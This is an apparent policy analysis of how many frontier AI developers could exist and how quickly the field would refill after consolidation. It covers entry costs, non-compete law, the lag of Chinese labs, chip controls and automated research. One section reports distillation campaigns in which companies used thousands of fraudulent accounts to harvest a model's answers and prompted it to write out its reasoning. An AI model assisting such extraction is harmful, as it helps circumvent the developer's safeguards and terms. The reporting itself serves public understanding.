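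Newer spin-offs have raised more money than Anthropic did at first, but the cost of keeping up has risen much faster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, the year it first released Claude. The $3 billion Safe Superintelligence has raised would have covered that almost seven times. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, the same money would last about four weeks.

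California law makes spin-offs easier. Since 1872 it has voided most contracts that stop people from working in their trade, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately start a competitor, as long as she takes no trade secrets. Employers elsewhere may be able to enforce non-compete clauses, and Google DeepMind has reportedly held some British staff to clauses lasting up to a year.

Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on noncompete clauses in 1985. The economist Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in comparable states. That effect is modest, but employers may enforce these clauses most aggressively against the few people able to lead a frontier laboratory.

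A government that wanted fewer developers could let AI companies use non-compete clauses. California generally bans these clauses but has an exception for owners who sell a business, so a merged national project could bind the founders it bought out. Congress or the state legislature would have to change the law to bind their employees. That change would also stop employees from leaving to start a competitor over a disagreement about safety, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

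### Rich outsiders

xAI was the fastest newcomer to build a frontier developer from nothing. Musk founded it in March 2023, and it says it built its first large data center, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 28 months after the founding. It scored 147.4 on the capabilities index, level with o3 at 147.3, according to Epoch AI.

xAI's rapid progress was expensive. The company had raised about $12 billion by the end of 2024 and another $10 billion in shares and debt around the time of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 150. A newcomer with enough money can apparently make up for weaker methods by using several times as much computation.

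Meta had already trained frontier models, but its Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. That summer it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Nine months later the laboratory released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is less than a month of progress. Much of Meta's speed advantage over xAI came from starting with data centers and a research staff.

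These costs deter new entrants more after a small reduction than after a large one. An outsider that must spend $12 billion to catch up would need 24 years to recover the money as the fourth firm in the example, but just over four years as the third. If a merger reduces four firms to three, the field might therefore stay at three without any further rule, while a reduction to two would need a barrier to keep a third firm from entering.

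Musk and Meta had other businesses to pay for the attempt and wanted more than the profit from selling AI, so their entry did not depend on such a calculation. A government could not expect to deter similar entrants by adding a few hundred million dollars a year to their costs.

An unsuccessful entrant can also leave behind data centers that other developers can use. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting out some of its data center capacity, including to Anthropic and Google. A newcomer might rent such capacity instead of building its own if it could outbid the established developers.

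### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Foreign developers are the quickest potential replacements because several already exist. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than fourteen.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also measure the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' hacking skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model from June. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

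| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the US model it matched overall | 6 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
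| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the hacking gap seems to have narrowed, although the October figure suggests it has not kept narrowing. The four-month average is the most doubtful figure in the table because Epoch AI reports that it corresponds to 8 points on the index, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

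Other sources describe a much smaller gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 percent in March. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at designing web pages.

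Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of attack-writing, it never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so in about 20. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that the model could not have seen in training. Chinese models probably look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are.

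Even if the eight-month estimate is right, these developers are within the one-year margin that Brundage and colleagues use to define frontier AI. Any American policy that removed a few American developers would leave all of these developers in place.

Developers just behind the frontier also need much less money and compute than those leading it. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet the following June it made what was probably the best open-weight model in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5, and came within two points of GPT-5 five months later. A permit threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered Kimi K2.5.

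### How followers catch up

Developers that cannot afford the leaders' research can copy some of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and examines how much of such a gap a follower can close.

**Published methods.** Several rivals released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first of its kind. Knowing that an idea works helps followers, even when its inventor keeps the details secret. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But followers still need time to experiment and then perhaps three months to train a model, and leaders can copy followers too. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods does much to close a tenfold gap.

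Developers routinely use distillation, training smaller, cheaper models on the answers of their own larger ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from training on their models' answers.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By October, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and that Alibaba's questions included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning.

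Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it campaigns for chip export controls and wants governments to stop the copying. But the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

"Core" may be too strong. Epoch AI's limited evidence suggests that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. Distilled copies also lose quality as they get smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while one of the larger distilled copies scored 72.6 percent and the smallest scored 28.9 percent. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and likewise concluded that distillation cannot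 reproduce all of a leading model's abilities (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, 2026).

If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is roughly 18 months behind. If distillation cuts the computation that developer needs by a factor of three to five, the delay falls to roughly five to nine months. The measured gaps are about that size, though total computing budgets are only a loose guide to the size of training runs.

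Leading developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic claims that its new defenses cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects a permanent cycle of evasion and new defenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defenses were looser. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published evidence that they did.

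If followers keep up by distilling the leaders' models, they need only one leading developer with weak defenses. A smaller field would make distillation somewhat easier to stop, because fewer companies would have to guard their models. A policy that slowed American developers would also leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy, which would presumably slow them too, though by an unknown amount.

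**Smuggled and rented chips.** The restricted chips that Chinese developers smuggle or rent abroad also help with distillation, because a developer needs chips to train its own model on the answers of the model it is distilling. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them.

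### What could hold the number down

Chip controls do the most to lower the success rate of attempts to enter the field. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese laboratories is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips quickly, and considers the outcome after that uncertain. Chip controls would hold back a new laboratory in the United States only if the government also decided who could buy or rent chips there.

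Agreements between states could limit foreign developers directly. The closest precedent is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, yet there are nine today. This is largely because of a treaty, inspections, control of the necessary materials and American promises to protect allies. AI is harder to contain because developers buy their chips from a commercial industry that sells millions, and because nobody can take back a model's parameters once a company has published them.

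Such an agreement is far off, judging by a first attempt to negotiate about distillation. When American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, The Straits Times reports.

High training costs are the only one of the three limits that needs no enforcement. They restrict who can lead but do less to restrict who can stay half a year behind, as Z.ai does on small revenue. They therefore keep most newcomers from building dangerous models if only the very best models are dangerous, but few if seven-month-old models already are.

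### Shrinking without any policy

The field might also shrink without government intervention. Three of the four American spin-offs from 2021 and 2022 stopped competing between March and August 2024, when larger companies hired their founders. They had apparently concluded that they could not raise enough money to keep training large models.

Costs have risen steeply since. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. The leaders' revenue is growing too. Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year, while its revenue has grown roughly fortyfold since mid-2025. Rising costs alone are therefore unlikely to push out Anthropic or OpenAI. They are a much greater threat to developers with little AI revenue,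 such as the newer spin-offs, unless a rich parent company or a state funds them.

Automated research could widen the gap further. A leading laboratory can use its best models to improve its own methods, and it has more computing power to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the gains noticeable but not game-changing. By October it found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. This is only weak evidence that research is speeding up, because more use doesn't necessarily produce more useful results.

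Suppose automation doubled the leaders' pace to 28 index points a year while everyone else continued at 14. A developer that is seven months behind today would be more than a year behind after about 17 months, and would no longer be at the frontier under Brundage and colleagues' definition. The field would shrink to the few developers with the best internal models. Followers could fall behind more slowly by distilling those models, but only while the leaders sold access to them, and they would have less to copy if a leader kept its best model for its own research.

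A government that wants fewer developers might then see that happen without passing a law, but it would not choose which ones remained. Officials would also have trouble noticing the change, because the leading developers' best models would not appear in public rankings.

### How long a reduction might last

The formula for arrivals and departures gives a range of answers. The second row uses the record of the twelve attempts since 2021, and the other rows use illustrative assumptions.

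| Conditions | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Years they stay | Extra developers in the long run | Time between arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 1 in 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 years |
| Record since 2021 | 2 | 1 in 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 years |
| A merger drives staff and investors to new laboratories | 6 | 1 in 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 year |
| Strict control of chips, at home and abroad | 3 | 1 in 24 | 6 | 0.75 | 8 years |
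| Costs keep rising faster than newcomers' revenue | 3 | 1 in 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 years |

Suppose the United States merged its seven developers into four and did nothing else. In the original example, the first replacement would arrive after about two years, and the number would return to seven after six years. If the pattern since 2021 continued, the first replacement would arrive after three years, and the number would settle at six. If the merger led many researchers to quit, the number could return to seven in three years. With strict chip control, a new developer would arrive every eight years and would usually be gone before the next one came.

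These waits assume that other laboratories are already partway to the frontier when the merger happens. A government that also closed those laboratories would gain roughly two more years, judging by xAI's 28 months. The estimates also assume that new developers arrive at a steady average rate, but one funded by a determined billionaire could arrive in the first year.

None of this would reduce the number of Chinese developers. If the American laboratories stopped improving and the Chinese ones kept their current pace, the American lead would last between four and eight months by the measurements above, or longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation. Unless China agreed to limit its own developers, the number of American developers could therefore stay low for years after the safety benefit was gone.
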